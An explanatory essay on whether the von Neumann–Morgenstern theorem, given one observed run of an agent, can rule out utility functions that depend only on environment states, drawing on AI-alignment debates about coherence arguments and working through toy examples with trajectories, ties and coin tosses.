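# Can the VNM theorem rule out a utility function over the environment from one observed trajectory?

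## The theorem, the question and where it came from

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved it in the 1940s. They showed that if an agent's preferences meet four conditions, called axioms, a utility function can describe those preferences. The function assigns a number to every possible outcome so that the agent always prefers the option with the higher average number. Economists apply the theorem to people and firms. Writers on artificial intelligence have also applied it to machines, and have argued over how much it implies about the behaviour of very capable ones.

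One narrow question from that argument concerns an observer who watches an agent act once, from start to finish, and suspects that it cares only about the state of its environment, not about its own actions as such. If we assume the VNM axioms, could anything the agent did prove the observer wrong?

### From preferences to a utility function

The theorem starts from preferences between lotteries. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and an outcome is whatever the preferences are about. *Why Any Rational Agent Must Maximize Utility*, a newsletter essay that explains the theorem to non-specialists, illustrates lotteries with fruit. A 30% chance of apples, a 20% chance of bananas and a 50% chance of cantaloupes is a lottery, and so is a certainty of apples. Any two lotteries p and q can be combined into a third by tossing a coin that lands heads with probability α, then playing p on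 heads and q on tails. The result is the mixture αp + (1 − α)q.

Write p ≽ q when the agent likes p at least as much as q, p ≻ q when it likes p strictly more, and p ~ q when it is indifferent. The axioms are then:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, p ≽ q or q ≽ p (or both, which is a tie).
2. Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
3. Continuity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, there is some probability α at which q ~ αp + (1 − α)r.
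4. Independence: for every lottery r and every α above 0, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.

The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". An agent that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cantaloupes and cantaloupes to apples might pay a dollar for each swap. After three swaps it holds the fruit it started with and is three dollars poorer. The other axioms have weaker support. The essay concedes that continuity is probably the most arbitrary of the four, and a commenter makes a similar complaint about independence, citing the Allais paradox. In this set of choices, some people break the axiom and, on reflection, see no reason to change their minds. That debate doesn't need to be settled here, because the question is what the utility function may depend on if the axioms hold.

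The fourth axiom needs the words "exactly when". The essay states only one direction (if p ≽ q, then the mixtures stand in the same order), which is too weak. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, A and B, and an agent strictly prefers a certainty of A to every other lottery but is indifferent among the rest. This agent satisfies the one-way version and the other three axioms, but no utility function describes it. Because it is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or B, A and B must have the same utility, which contradicts its strict preference for A.

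The proof constructs the utility function. For a finite set of outcomes, it gives the best one utility 1 and the worst one utility 0. If the best and the worst tie, all the outcomes tie, and any constant function works. Continuity guarantees that every other outcome is as good as some mixture of the best and the worst, and the probability of the best outcome in that mixture becomes the outcome's utility. If mangoes are best and durians worst, and the agent is indifferent between pomelos and an 80% chance of mangoes with a 20% chance of durians, then pomelos get 0.8. Independence lets one replace each fruit in a lottery with its mango–durian equivalent without changing how much the agent likes the whole, which reduces the lottery to a single gamble between mangoes and durians. The chance of mangoes in that gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities, which is the expected utility,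 and the agent prefers the lottery where that chance is higher.

The resulting numbers are unique up to a positive scale and a shift, so the only allowed changes are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them. Squaring the utilities, for instance, keeps mangoes above pomelos and pomelos above durians, but it lowers pomelos from 0.8 to 0.64. The agent would then prefer a 70% chance of mangoes (with durians otherwise) to a certainty of pomelos, whereas before it preferred the pomelos. The sizes of the utilities therefore come from the lotteries, and without them only the order of the outcomes would mean anything.

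The theorem assumes that the agent has preferences over all lotteries, and even two outcomes give infinitely many, one for each probability. No agent ever faces more than a tiny fraction of them. An observer sees only the agent's choices, each made from a menu, the set of options open to the agent at the time. Economists speak of a revealed preference when they attribute a preference to an agent because it chose one option while another was available. A single choice reveals little, since an agent that takes x over y may like x better or may be indifferent, and the choice carries no direct information about options that were not on the menu.

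### States, trajectories and policies

The theorem also doesn't specify what the outcomes are. The proof works equally well whether they are pieces of fruit or whole possible worlds.

An environment has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, and at each step it can stay where it is or switch to the other state. If it switches and then stays, its trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, is A, switch, B, stay, B. The state sequence without the actions is A, B, B.

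The outcome could be the final state, the state sequence or the whole trajectory. A utility function is environment-based if it depends only on states of the environment, or on sequences of them, and not on the agent's actions. One simple kind assigns each state a number, called a state reward, and adds up the rewards over the sequence. If state A has reward 0 and state B has reward 1, the sequence A, B, B has utility 2. This kind of function gives A, B, A, B and A, A, B, B the same utility, because each contains two As and two Bs. A function over whole state sequences can rate one far above the other and still be environment-based.

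So far, the state sequence determines the actions. If it is A, B, B, the agent switched and then stayed. If we add a third action, humming, which leaves the state unchanged just as staying does, then "A, stay, A" and "A, hum, A" are different trajectories with the same state sequence. An environment-based function has to value them equally.

A trajectory also contains much less information than a policy, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise. If the agent can only stay or switch, a two-step run has three possible decision points (at the start, after staying and after switching), and any one trajectory passes through two of them. Over ten steps there are 1,023 decision points, and a trajectory passes through ten. A great many policies therefore produce the same trajectory.

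The phrase "total ordering" is also ambiguous. In mathematics it usually means a strict ranking, in which no two different outcomes tie. People who discuss utility also use it for a ranking that compares every two outcomes but allows ties, which is all that the completeness axiom requires. The zero utility function, which gives every outcome the value 0, therefore represents preferences that satisfy all four axioms. Excluding it would take a separate assumption that the agent ranks outcomes strictly. That assumption could not extend to all mixtures of outcomes, because if an agent ranks three outcomes strictly, continuity makes it indifferent between the middle one and some mixture of the other two.

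### How the question arose

The question grew out of a dispute about "coherence arguments". According to these arguments, an agent that departs from the standard theory of rational choice follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. A common next step is to argue that a machine much cleverer than people would have no such failures that people could notice, that people should therefore model it as an expected utility maximiser, and that expected utility maximisers are dangerous. Rohin Shah (2018) objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that calling something an expected utility maximiser does not help predict what it will do, because every possible policy maximises some utility function.

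Let h be the history so far and a the next action. Shah sets U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Only an agent that always follows the policy earns 1 at every step. In the two-state environment, if the policy is "always switch", switching earns 1 and staying earns 0, so an agent that switches between A and B for ever maximises U. The same construction works for two of Shah's own examples, a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A".

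The construction needs a small change if runs can end. Suppose the policy is to act twice and then press an off switch, which earns 3 points in total. An agent that doesn't press the switch loses the third point, but it can then follow the policy's instructions for the new situation and keep earning points indefinitely. Awarding no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed this out, and Shah agreed, saying he had been assuming that runs never end.

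Shah anticipated the worry that his argument would leave the VNM theorem with no content. He noted that when every action has a certain result, the axioms about lotteries impose no constraint, so the theorem requires only transitive preferences over outcomes. An observer who sees the agent pick one history over another can always meet that requirement by ranking the chosen history higher. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about a single run, saying that whatever history of behaviour an agent exhibits, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Shah granted that the theorem becomes more interesting when outcomes are snapshots of the world at a particular time, but he saw no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function would take that form.

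Shah acknowledged that the idea was not new. Grace (2021) argues against his conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* and attributes the position to "Rohin Shah, and probably others".

A commenter under Shah's post thought that Shah had picked the wrong kind of utility function, and that the coherence arguments concern only functions of the state of the world, not of actions. The commenter proposed a cleaner setting with a sharp boundary between agent and environment, an unknown rule for how actions change the state, and states that contain no log of past actions, and doubted that anything like Shah's construction would work there. The condition about the log is essential because, if each state recorded everything the agent had done, a function of the state alone could assign utility based on that record, and leaving actions out of the utility function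 would exclude nothing.

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes the same complaint. It holds that coherence was only ever about whether a system maximises utility over "some specific stuff" (final states, in that theorem), not whether it maximises some function over anything at all.

Shah's answer to the commenter did not address the technical doubt. He asked instead why one should assume that an AI system has preferences over world states. He said there might well be reasons, for instance that people will want to build goal-directed agents. But anyone who gives such a reason has already granted his point, since the construction was meant only to show that some further reason is necessary. Another reader noticed that the money pump disappears once histories count as outcomes, because an agent may simply value having gone round the circle. Shah agreed, and said that VNM applies to any set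 of outcomes, whether states or histories, so restricting it to states is a stronger assumption. Someone in the same discussion mentioned Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Ngo judged Shah broadly correct but found the issue more complex than Shah had made it, and he later added a note that he no longer trusted the two definitions he had used.

None of this settled whether leaving actions out of the utility function makes some behaviour impossible to explain. The role of VNM also remained unclear, because the commenter had expressly set that theorem aside. One possible reason for doing so, given in a comment under *What are we assuming about utility functions*, is that only two of the four axioms concern coherence, and those two do not mention probability. Asking the question about VNM combines the commenter's restriction on utility functions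 with a theorem that does not impose it.

### What it takes to rule a utility function out

A utility function fits observed behaviour if some optimal policy for it would produce that behaviour. If actions have random outcomes, "would produce" means that the policy gives the observed behaviour a probability above zero. An observation rules out a class of utility functions if no function in the class fits. Both definitions assume that the observer knows which actions are available at each step and what each action leads to, or the probabilities of its possible outcomes.

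Ruling out a class of utility functions is far harder than ruling out one of its members. Take again the agent that starts in A, switches to B and stays there. A state reward of 1 for A and 0 for B does not fit, because the agent's run is worth 1 and staying in A throughout would have been worth 3. The reverse assignment, 0 for A and 1 for B, does fit. The behaviour rules out state rewards as a class only if no pair of rewards fits it, and it rules out environment-based functions only if no function of the state sequence fits it, however contrived.

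Because the definition of fit uses the word "some", a function fits if any one of its optimal policies matches what the agent did. A stricter definition would require every optimal policy to match, which would exclude functions under which the observed behaviour only ties for best with other behaviour. Fit also implies nothing about how the agent works internally. Motors wired to a random number generator compute no utilities, yet a function of Shah's kind fits whatever they do.

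## One trajectory when every action has a certain result

In the simplest case, the observer knows exactly what each action leads to and records the states and actions from one run. The observer could rule out a utility function over the environment only by seeing a run that no function of the state sequence fits. No such run exists, because a single function fits every possible run.

### The zero utility function

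Let U give every outcome the value 0. Every action then has utility 0, which is the highest available. This is also true when results are uncertain, because an average of zeros is 0. Every policy is therefore optimal for U, so U fits any behaviour.

U is also environment-based, since it gives every trajectory the same value, whatever its actions. For the same reason, it belongs to the class of functions that depend only on actions, so its fit is no evidence about whether the agent cares about the environment or its actions. Since U always fits, no observed behaviour can rule out every environment-based function, however long or strange the behaviour is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly notes that every possible pattern of visits to states is optimal if the reward for states is constant.

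The theorem could still exclude U if an agent that is indifferent between everything broke one of the axioms. It breaks none of them. For any lotteries p, q and r:

1. Completeness holds because p ≽ q and q ≽ p are both true.
2. Transitivity holds because its conclusion, p ≽ r, is true whatever p and r are.
3. Continuity holds because q ties with every mixture of p and r, so any α will do.
4. Independence holds because p ≽ q is always true and so is the comparison between the two mixtures. The words "exactly when" then connect two true statements.

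Some versions of the axioms look more demanding. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) states the theorem and its proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. Its continuity axiom says that if p ≽ q, q ≽ r and the agent strictly prefers p to r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q and another is strictly worse. An agent that is indifferent between all options still satisfies this axiom, because it never strictly prefers p to r.

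No agent could satisfy the axiom without its condition about strict preference. If p, q and r were all the same lottery, the axiom would then require that lottery to be strictly better than itself.

Li also splits independence into two conditions. The first is that mixing both sides with a third lottery preserves a strict preference, and this again never applies to an indifferent agent. The second is that mixing preserves ties, which is trivially true when everything ties. Li proves that the two conditions together are equivalent to the usual "exactly when" version of independence.

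The existence proof has a separate case for this agent. When the best and worst outcomes tie, Li sets the utility of every outcome to 0. The theorem itself therefore yields the zero utility function for some agents that obey its axioms.

The VNM axioms are about what an agent prefers, and they include no rule for settling ties. An indifferent agent could take whichever action comes first in the alphabet, or follow a bricklaying manual. Nobody who watched a robot lay bricks for ten hours would conclude that it was indifferent to everything. Their disbelief may be reasonable, but it depends on the added assumption that an indifferent agent chooses at random. An agent that tossed a coin between two actions at each of ten steps would produce any particular run with a probability of only 1 in 1,024, and a neat row of bricks would be much less likely still.

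### Attempts to exclude indifference

The simplest remedy is to exclude constant functions. Almost any natural class of utility functions contains a constant one, which permits every action, so without this exclusion the class predicts nothing. A milder version admits only functions under which the agent's actions change how much utility it can expect, which rules out the zero function in every environment. In both cases, the observer chooses which functions to consider, and the agent could have preferences that the observer left out.

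Decision theory has a formal precedent for excluding universal indifference. The fifth axiom of Leonard Savage's 1954 theory of choice, as *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013) sets it out, requires the agent to strictly prefer at least one consequence to another.

Savage needed the axiom because he worked out the agent's probabilities from its preferences between bets, whereas the VNM theorem starts from lotteries with known probabilities. An agent that would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. An agent that doesn't care about prizes has no preference between the two bets, so its preferences reveal nothing about what it expects.

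Adding Savage's axiom to the other four would achieve very little here, because it requires only one strict preference, which could be about anything. Suppose we add an unreachable third state, C, to the two-state environment. A function that gives −1 to any sequence containing C and 0 to all others is environment-based and not constant, so it satisfies the axiom. Like the zero function, it also makes everything the agent can do equally good.

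Richard Ngo ran into the same difficulty when he tried to define coherence for an agent with preferences over states. He pointed out that if a coherent agent may choose freely between equally good options, then any behaviour is consistent with indifference. He didn't find it realistic that a superintelligent machine would be indifferent about the effects of most of its actions, so he considered excluding preferences that involve indifference too often. But he objected that this would make the definition subjective, because someone has to decide how often is too often.

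A commenter on Ngo's essay proposed a criterion that leaves less to judgement. Suppose we draw the state rewards at random from a continuous distribution, one that gives zero probability to any set of zero area (or zero volume, for three or more states). Then the agent has more than one optimal trajectory with probability zero.

The two-state environment shows why ties are so rare under this assumption. Let the reward be a for state A and b for state B, and let the agent start in A and make two moves. Staying both times gives the sequence AAA, worth 3a. Switching and then staying gives ABB, worth a + 2b. These are equal only if a = b. If we plot every pair of rewards (a, b) on a plane, the pairs with a = b form a diagonal line, which has zero area.

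*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves the general version. If x lists how many times a run visits each state and r lists the states' rewards, the run is worth x·r, the sum of each count times its reward. Two runs with different lists x and x′ tie only when (x − x′)·r = 0. The rewards that satisfy this form a line with two states, a plane with three, and in general a set with one dimension fewer than the space of all rewards. A continuous distribution over rewards gives such a set zero probability. If there are finitely many lists, there are finitely many pairs, so the probability that any two tie for first place is also zero.

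*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extends this to agents that discount later rewards and to actions with random results. It replaces the lists with "visit distributions", which record how much time the agent can expect to spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. Almost every reward function has exactly one optimal visit distribution from each state.

This result holds for state rewards, but it can't rule out the zero function, because an event of zero probability can still be possible. Under a continuous distribution, every particular choice of a and b has zero probability, including a = 0 and b = 1, so excluding functions for that reason would exclude all of them. At most, the result could show that ties are unlikely.

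Even that depends on the distribution. A function that counts paperclips gives the same value to any two states with the same number of paperclips, wherever the paperclips are. Simple goals in a complicated world tend to produce such ties. If people build agents with simple goals, drawing a separate random reward for every state is a poor model of where utility functions come from. The commenter described the criterion as "a little less subjective" but still subjective.

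The result also does not break every tie. AAB and ABA each visit A twice and B once, so without discounting both are worth 2a + b whatever the rewards are.

### A strict ranking of state sequences

Suppose we grant the assumption in a strong form, in which the agent ranks all state sequences with no ties. This excludes the zero function and any other utility function that gives two different sequences the same value. If indifference were the only obstacle, some run could now show that the agent has no environment-based utility function.

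With two moves from A, the possible state sequences are AAA, AAB, ABA and ABB, which can be strictly ranked in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. The observer sees ABA. The agent could have brought about any of the four sequences, so a ranking fits if and only if ABA is at the top. The other three can follow in any order, which leaves 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 rankings. The observation eliminates the other 18, but it would have to eliminate all 24 to show that the agent has no such ranking.

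Each of the six rankings can be represented by a VNM utility function. If ABA gets utility 3, the other sequences get 2, 1 and 0 in ranked order, and the agent compares lotteries by expected utility, then its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The agent is indifferent between some lotteries, but never between two different sequences.

The argument would work for any sequence the agent chose, not just ABA, because any sequence can be ranked first. The same is true in larger environments. If n sequences are possible, one run is consistent with 1/n of the strict rankings. For ten moves between two states, that is 1 in 1,024, but the number of remaining rankings still has more than 2,600 digits.

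Several decisions in one run don't give several chances to catch the agent in a contradiction. The agent that produced ABA decided twice. It gave up AAA and AAB by switching at the start, then gave up ABB by switching back. The second menu was what remained of the first, and ABA was on both, so the two decisions together show only that the agent likes ABA at least as much as each of the other three trajectories.

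A violation of transitivity needs a cycle, in which the agent prefers p to q, q to r and r to p. For every member of a cycle, the agent prefers some other member to it. A single run shows only that the agent prefers the observed sequence to each alternative. It doesn't compare the alternatives with each other, so no cycle can form. A longer run doesn't help, because each new menu is a subset of the previous one and still contains the sequence that eventually occurs.

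The same fact limits what the observer can learn. The run shows which sequence the agent prefers in the three pairs that include ABA, but not in the three pairs among AAA, AAB and ABB. If the observer jammed the switch for the first move and ran the agent again, only AAA and AAB would be available. Of the six rankings that fit the first run, three put AAA higher and three put AAB higher, so the observer couldn't predict the choice. The observer also learns nothing about the sizes of the utilities, since 100, 2, 1 and 0 fit the run as well as 3, 2, 1 and 0.

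The result is the same if we consider only utility functions of the final state, the kind that *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* is about. The run ABA ends in A, so an agent that strictly prefers ending in A to ending in B would be equally content with ABA and AAA. The run rules out the opposite preference but not this one. When every action has a certain result, we can always choose a utility function that ranks the final state the agent reached highest.

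### Actions with the same effect

Shah's construction gives an agent utility for taking the prescribed actions. For a single run with certain results, a similar construction works for a function of the environment alone, though the commenter who objected to Shah's doubted that any would. The function can assign 1 to the observed state sequence and 0 to every other sequence, or it can rank the sequences strictly with the observed one on top. However, leaving out the actions causes a problem when two actions have the same effect.

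Humming, the third action from the two-state environment, leaves the state unchanged, just as staying does. If we add it back, two moves allow nine trajectories but still only four state sequences.

| State sequence | Actions that produce it | Number of trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | stay or hum, then stay or hum | 4 |
| AAB | stay or hum, then switch | 2 |
| ABA | switch, then switch | 1 |
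| ABB | switch, then stay or hum | 2 |

Suppose the agent hums and then switches. A utility function that ranks AAB highest fits this behavior. But staying and then switching also produces AAB, so it is also optimal. The function is therefore consistent with the humming but doesn't predict it. A function that can also depend on actions can predict the humming, because it can rank humming and then switching above every other trajectory.

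Assuming that state sequences are strictly ranked doesn't remove this tie, and neither does the argument from continuous distributions. The proof in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that if a reward function has two optimal visit distributions, then two actions with different effects must both be optimal at some state, and that this has zero probability. Staying and humming have the same effect, so the proof doesn't cover their tie, which remains under every state reward.

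The answer here depends on the definition of fit. Under the stricter definition, which requires every optimal policy to match, a single hum would rule out every utility function over the environment, because staying would always have been just as good.

The stricter definition would have refuted the class even if the agent had stayed, because humming would have been just as good. An agent that cared only about its environment would count as refuted the first time it did anything other than switch. When two actions tie, the agent still has to do something, and under this definition its choice counts as proof that they didn't tie. The VNM axioms don't support this, since they explicitly allow ties.

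The proposal that every trajectory should have its own utility has a similar problem. If "trajectory" means the state sequence, the proposal is the strict ranking that failed above. If it means the states and actions together, staying and humming must have different utilities, which no environment-based function can give them. The class of allowed functions is then empty before the agent moves, so observing the agent cannot rule out anything more.

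Whether two actions have the same effect depends on what the states include. If the state of the environment includes the sound in the room, humming leads to a different state than staying quietly does, and a utility function over the environment can rank the humming run highest. The observer therefore has to decide what the states include before drawing conclusions from a run.

### A record of behaviour and a rule

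A ranking that puts the observed sequence first accounts for a completed run, but it may not explain the agent. Commenters discussed this question under *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, a LessWrong essay by the user Plinthist. Plinthist argued that for any model of an agent's behaviour, one can construct a utility function that assigns the highest utility to acting as the model specifies.

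A commenter disagreed and gave the counterexample of an agent that always chooses to go from state A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. The commenter inferred that the agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and that no utility function can represent those preferences. Plinthist replied that this is true only for a function of the current state. If the function can depend on the agent's actions and whole history, it is trivial to construct one that rewards following the pattern.

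The commenter then distinguished between a record and a rule. A record lists each of the agent's actions and the history before it. Having seen A, B, C, A, one can choose any function that ranks ABCA above ABC, ABC above AB and AB above A. The commenter accepted that a record always has such a function but called it useless. The record doesn't determine whether ABCAB or ABCAA ranks higher, so it doesn't predict the agent's next move from ABCA. A rule such as "in A, always go to B" does predict that move. The commenter claimed that a utility function is no longer guaranteed to exist once one generalises from the record to a rule, and that no utility function was compatible with the rule in the example.

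The distinction is sound, but the claim about rules is too strong. Plinthist answered it with a function that prefers sequences in which the agent follows the rule at every step. Plinthist added that if the agent has complete information, the function could instead prefer sequences in which B follows A. That version doesn't mention actions, so it is environment-based. For example, a sequence of three moves from A could score one point each time B follows A, C follows B or A follows C. ABCA would score 3, and every other sequence would score less.

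Even a utility function of the momentary state is consistent with the counterexample if it can assign the same utility to different states. When the agent goes from A to B but could have stayed, this shows at most that it likes B at least as much as A. If it then goes from B to C and back to A, the three comparisons together imply that it likes all three states equally, which a constant function represents. The commenter gets a contradiction only if each move reveals a strict preference.

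So the record and the rule both have environment-based functions, but the commenter's complaint about prediction remains, and it applies equally to the agent that produced ABA. That agent may follow the rule "always switch", in which case its third move will take it to B, or the rule "switch twice, then stay", in which case it will remain in A. A function that gives one point for each step consistent with the first rule fits the run, and so does the corresponding function for the second rule. Both functions depend only on the state sequence and satisfy the axioms, yet they predict different third moves.

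## One choice when actions have chancy results

When every action has a certain result, one trajectory can't rule out every strict ranking of the outcomes, because an observer can always rank the outcome that occurred at the top, independently of the utilities of the others. The expected utility of a lottery, however, is an average over its possible outcomes, so an agent that obeys the VNM axioms can't prefer a lottery to every outcome it might produce. A single choice can therefore rule out every strict ranking if the agent picks a lottery when it could have had any of the lottery's possible outcomes for certain.

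### A coin toss between two outcomes

Suppose the agent in the two-state environment starts in A and makes one move. Staying always produces the state sequence AA, which we call X, and switching always produces AB, which we call Y. The agent can now also toss, which produces X or Y with equal probability. The observer sees the agent toss.

The flip has expected utility ½u(X) + ½u(Y). If u(X) is 1 and u(Y) is 0, the flip has expected utility 0.5, and the agent should have stayed, which has utility 1. If the utilities are the other way round, it should have switched. The average of two different numbers is less than the larger one, so flipping is optimal only if u(X) = u(Y). This one choice therefore rules out both strict rankings of X and Y. The same is true of a biased coin, provided it can land either way.

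The independence axiom gives the same result directly. Suppose X ≻ Y, and mix each side half and half with X. The left side is still X and the right side is now the flip, so X ≻ flip. By choosing the flip, the agent passed over a better option. Lotito gives an intuitive reading of the axiom in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. Staying gives X on both tails and heads, while tossing gives X on tails and Y on heads. The two differ only on heads, so an agent that prefers X to Y should pick X there too.

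The toss does not rule out the zero utility function, or any other function that assigns X and Y equal utility, whatever values it assigns to outcomes that are out of reach. The toss therefore rules out environment-based functions only if we have already assumed that the agent ranks state sequences strictly.

Under that assumption, the toss is consistent with a utility function that may also depend on actions, but not with one that depends only on the sequence of environment states. There are now four possible trajectories. Suppose staying has utility 0, switching 1, tossing and ending in A 2, and tossing and ending in B 3. No two trajectories tie, and tossing is the best action, with an expected utility of 2.5.

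The result depends on what the states include, as with humming. If they include a coin left on the table after a toss, an environment-based function can rank sequences with that coin highest, and the refutation no longer works.

### Larger menus

The same reasoning extends to any finite menu. Suppose the agent chooses a lottery p that is a weighted average of other lotteries on the menu, q₁ to qₙ, with positive weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. Writing U for expected utility, we have

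U(p) = w₁U(q₁) + … + wₙU(qₙ).

If p is optimal, none of the q's is worth more than p. If a q with positive weight were worth less, the average would be less than U(p), which is impossible. So every q with positive weight must be worth exactly as much as p. Those with zero weight can be worth less.

A tie between lotteries doesn't have to be a tie between outcomes. Suppose there are four outcomes, W, X, Y and Z, and the menu has three lotteries: a flip between W and X, a flip between Y and Z, and an equal four-way lottery over all of them. The agent chooses the four-way lottery. This is the average of the two flips, so the flips must tie, which means that

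u(W) + u(X) = u(Y) + u(Z).

Utilities of 1, 4, 2 and 3 satisfy the equation, since both sides equal 5. All three lotteries then have an expected utility of 2.5, though no two outcomes have the same utility. Choosing an average is therefore compatible with a strict ranking of the outcomes.

The choice eliminates 16 of the 24 strict rankings of W, X, Y and Z. If W and X are the two best outcomes, the sum of their utilities is too large for the equation to hold. The sum is also too large if they rank first and third, because the better of W and X then ranks above the better of Y and Z, and the worse of W and X ranks above the worse of Y and Z. The equation can hold only if one of the two pairs contains both the best and the worst outcome, which is true of the remaining 8 rankings.

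When results were certain, only the order of the utilities mattered, but now their sizes matter too. Squaring 1, 4, 2 and 3 keeps their order but gives 1, 16, 4 and 9. The flip between W and X then has an expected utility of 8.5, the flip between Y and Z has 6.5, and the four-way lottery has 7.5, so the four-way lottery is no longer optimal.

Now add two more lotteries to the menu, a flip between W and Y and a flip between X and Z. The four-way lottery is the average of these two as well, so choosing it also requires

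u(W) + u(Y) = u(X) + u(Z).

Subtracting this equation from the first gives u(X) − u(Y) = u(Y) − u(X), so u(X) = u(Y), and therefore u(W) = u(Z). The choice now rules out every strict ranking, even though no available action guaranteed any of the four outcomes.

So the general test has two steps. The first is to find every way of writing the chosen lottery as an average of others on the menu, and to write each resulting tie as a linear equation in the utilities of the outcomes. The second is to check whether the equations together force some two outcomes to have the same utility. If they do, no strict ranking fits. If they don't, at least one does. As with random state rewards, each pair of outcomes ties only on a lower-dimensional slice of the solutions, and finitely many such slices can't cover them all.

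If the chosen lottery is not an average of other lotteries on the menu, there are no equations and some strict ranking always fits. A guaranteed outcome is never an average of other lotteries, so neither the runs in the previous section nor an agent's choice of a guaranteed outcome from a menu full of gambles can refute strict rankings.

### Ties that the axioms require

If an agent strictly ranks three outcomes and obeys the axioms, continuity makes the middle outcome tie with some mixture of the other two. Forbidding ties between lotteries as well as between outcomes would therefore exclude every such agent, even though it would make choosing the four-way lottery from the three-item menu enough for a refutation.

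For example, if X, Y and Z have utilities 1, 0.6 and 0, the agent is indifferent between getting Y for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of X and a 40% chance of Z. Independence then implies more ties, because the agent stays indifferent when both options are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. An agent with only two outcomes can avoid such ties by ranking all lotteries by the chance of the better outcome.

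An observer could require only that no two lotteries on this menu tie. As with state rewards, a continuous distribution over utilities would make such ties improbable, but a simple goal can produce them. If W, X, Y and Z are worlds with one, four, two and three paperclips, an agent whose utility is the number of paperclips is indifferent among all three lotteries on the original menu.

### What the observer has to know

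In the toss example, the agent ends up in A or in B. If it ends in A, the state sequence is AA, the same as if it had stayed. A strict preference for AA explains staying, so the observer has to know that the agent tossed.

The refutation also requires both X and Y to be available for certain. If the agent had been unable to stay, the toss would have been its only chance of getting X, and choosing the toss over Y would show only that it likes X at least as much as Y.

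The exact probabilities hardly matter for the toss, but they matter a great deal for the four-way lottery. Suppose the chances of W and X are 26% and 24% rather than 25% each. The lottery is then no longer an average of the two flips, so the choice doesn't imply a tie. With utilities of 4 for W, 1 for X, 2 for Y and 3 for Z, the lottery is worth 2.53 and each flip 2.5, so the agent strictly prefers the lottery. An observer who believed that the four chances were equal would infer a tie that need not exist.

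The observer also has to know what the agent believes. The VNM theorem takes the probabilities in each lottery as given, but an agent acts on the probabilities it believes. Suppose the agent strictly prefers X to Y but wrongly believes that the controls are broken and that staying would move it to B, just as switching does. It then tosses because it thinks that is its only chance of getting X. An observer who knows that the controls work, and assumes the agent knows this too, would conclude that the agent is indifferent between X and Y.

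Richard Ngo made this into a general objection in his essay on coherent behaviour. He considered calling an agent coherent if, for some initial beliefs (a prior) and some coherent preferences, it always takes the action it believes to be best, updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule. He concluded that no observed behaviour would be incoherent by this definition, because we see only a limited number of actions and some pathological prior will justify all of them. To justify a single choice, the agent need only believe that the action it took will probably lead to its favourite outcome and that every other action will lead to something worse.

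Ngo found the term "reasonable" very vague as a constraint on priors and saw no consensus on what it means. He also thought that we can't deduce an agent's beliefs from its behaviour or, in general, from its internal representations. The coin-toss refutation therefore needs an assumption about beliefs that the VNM theorem doesn't provide. That assumption is much safer if the agent has been pressing the same three buttons for a year than if it has never seen them before.

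### The parent with one treat

Suppose the observer has all this information and concludes that X and Y tie. The agent may still have had a definite reason for tossing. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives the example of a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children whom she likes equally well. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather flip a coin than give it to either one outright.

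The idea goes back to Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). Bradley and Stefánsson present his case in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*. An impartial decision-maker can give a good to Robbie, give it to Bobbie or toss a fair coin to decide who gets it. Many people would say tossing the coin is best because it gives both of them a chance.

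These preferences break the VNM axioms if the outcomes are just who gets the treat. When X ~ Y, independence implies that the flip is as good as either. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, add that a strict preference for randomising violates even a weaker condition called betweenness, which says that a mixture of two options can't be better than both or worse than both. No utility function over who gets the treat describes the mother's preferences, not even the zero function, which makes the flip no better than handing over the treat.

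Yet the zero function also fits her choice, because an indifferent parent might flip a coin too, and one flip looks the same in both cases. An observer can tell them apart if the toss carries a small loss. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, the decision-maker either gives a good to one person or tosses a coin between two others, and the winner receives slightly less of it. Suppose the whole good is worth 1 whoever gets it, and the reduced good is worth 0.99. The toss is then worth 0.99, so an expected utility maximiser would refuse it. Choosing the toss rules out every utility function that rates the whole good above the reduced one whoever receives each, including functions that rate all recipients equally. The zero function still fits, but only because it rates the whole good and the reduced good the same.

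Bradley and Stefánsson see two ways to make sense of the person who tosses anyway. One is to include the chances in the outcomes, so that a treat won by a fair toss is a different outcome from a treat handed over. The preferences then formally satisfy the axioms, and the refutation disappears for the same reason as when the coin was left on the table. The other is to keep the simple outcomes and give up the assumption that half a chance of a good is worth half as much as the good. If a chance c were worth the square root of c to each person, for instance, a half-chance would be worth about 0.71. Two half-chances would then be worth 1.41, compared with 1 for giving the good to one person outright, so tossing the coin would easily be worth a small loss. They leave open which approach is better.

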